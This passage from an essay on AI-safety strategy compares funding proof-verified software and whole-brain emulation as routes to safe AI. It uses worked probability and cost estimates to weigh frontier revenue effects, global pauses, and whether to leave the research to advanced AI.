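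The best reply is that such tools also make frontier AI more profitable. ARIA expects success to allow the safe use of AI in areas that now need constant human oversight. Suppose a power company lets an AI propose changes to its control software, and its engineers can review 50 proposals a day. If a proof checker can approve 5,000 a day, the company will probably buy much more AI, and the developer can spend the extra revenue on training its next model. The power company's software may well be safer, but the next model would arrive sooner, without any guarantee about how it would behave.

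That drawback seems acceptable for software that attackers are likely to target anyway, because any one programme adds little to frontier companies' revenue and verified software protects people from whichever model comes next. Google DeepMind's work on Signal raises a different problem: frontier companies may pay for the tools themselves. In that case, public funders would do better to concentrate on what companies are unlikely to provide, such as specifications anyone can inspect and independent checks of the companies' claims.

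For emulation, the equivalent is neuroscience that helps developers understand motivation. The case for this is much weaker so far, because nobody has shown that knowing how the brain produces compassion would improve an AI system.

### Slowing the frontier so that the routes can catch up

Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA included a version of this idea for proofs, since it relied on rival countries agreeing to hold back unrestricted AI. For emulation, the clearest statement comes from a critic, the memo's author, who thinks that turning emulations into safe superintelligence could work only if a global moratorium stopped everyone from improving de novo AI, but doesn't expect one. The wider calls in 2026 for a slower pace, such as Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's, aim to give safety work in general more time.

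If emulation takes 12 months and pauses also last 12 months on average, the memo's formula gives a chance of e^(−1), or 37%, that an emulation arrives in time. Finishing a month sooner would raise the chance to 40%, and so would making the average pause a month longer. The $100 million donation saves nine days, so persuading governments to accept a pause that lasts nine days longer on average would help about as much.

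If pauses last six months on average, adding a month to the pause helps almost twice as much as saving a month of work. If they last five years on average, saving a month of work helps about five times as much as adding a month to the pause. Supporters of emulation should therefore prioritize diplomacy while any pause looks fragile, and laboratory work once it looks secure.

The best reply is that a pause wouldn't by itself favour these two routes. It would also help researchers who study how ordinary AI models work or how to control them, and they might use the time better because they can experiment on existing systems. The case for verified software is stronger because operators could install verified programs throughout a pause.

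Not everyone who wants to slow frontier AI supports emulation research. The essay opposes it because its author wants to delay AGI for as long as possible.

### Leaving the work to AI

The memo's author also gives a reason to wait. Advanced AI would be able to do far more than today's researchers, so it would make most of their results obsolete. The author thinks that working out the update rules, in particular, needs AI close to AGI and that nobody can usefully do it before then. Dalrymple reasoned similarly about proofs when he decided not to fund abilities that he expected frontier models to gain anyway.

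Waiting makes most sense when costs are falling quickly and delay does little harm. Suppose verifying a water company's control software costs $10 million today and the price halves every year. Waiting three years would save $8.75 million. But if the unverified software has a 5% chance each year of allowing an attack that does $100 million of damage, the expected loss over those three years is about $15 million, so the company should verify now. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only about $3 million and the company should wait.

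Waiting on emulation causes no such losses, so the case for waiting is stronger there. That case is weakest for work that takes months however capable the AI is. The memo argues that scanning a mouse early would save no time, because AI could do it while the neurons for the update rules grew. But its own schedule puts the mouse emulation after the first results on update rules. If earlier research on staining saved a month by preventing one failed attempt at that stage, the memo's result would rise from 0.3 to 1 basis point per billion dollars.

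That research would be cheaper and less risky than scanning a whole mouse brain now, and might justify the memo's favourable view of $10 million.

Waiting also means relying on AI to develop brain emulation, which people wanted partly because they didn't trust AI. If an AI designed the update rules, scanned the brain and tested the emulation, people would need some way to tell whether the result was the person they had chosen. Researchers who had already emulated a mouse, and seen how their own attempts failed, would be better able to judge. The memo's calculation counts only the time that early research saves, not this experience.
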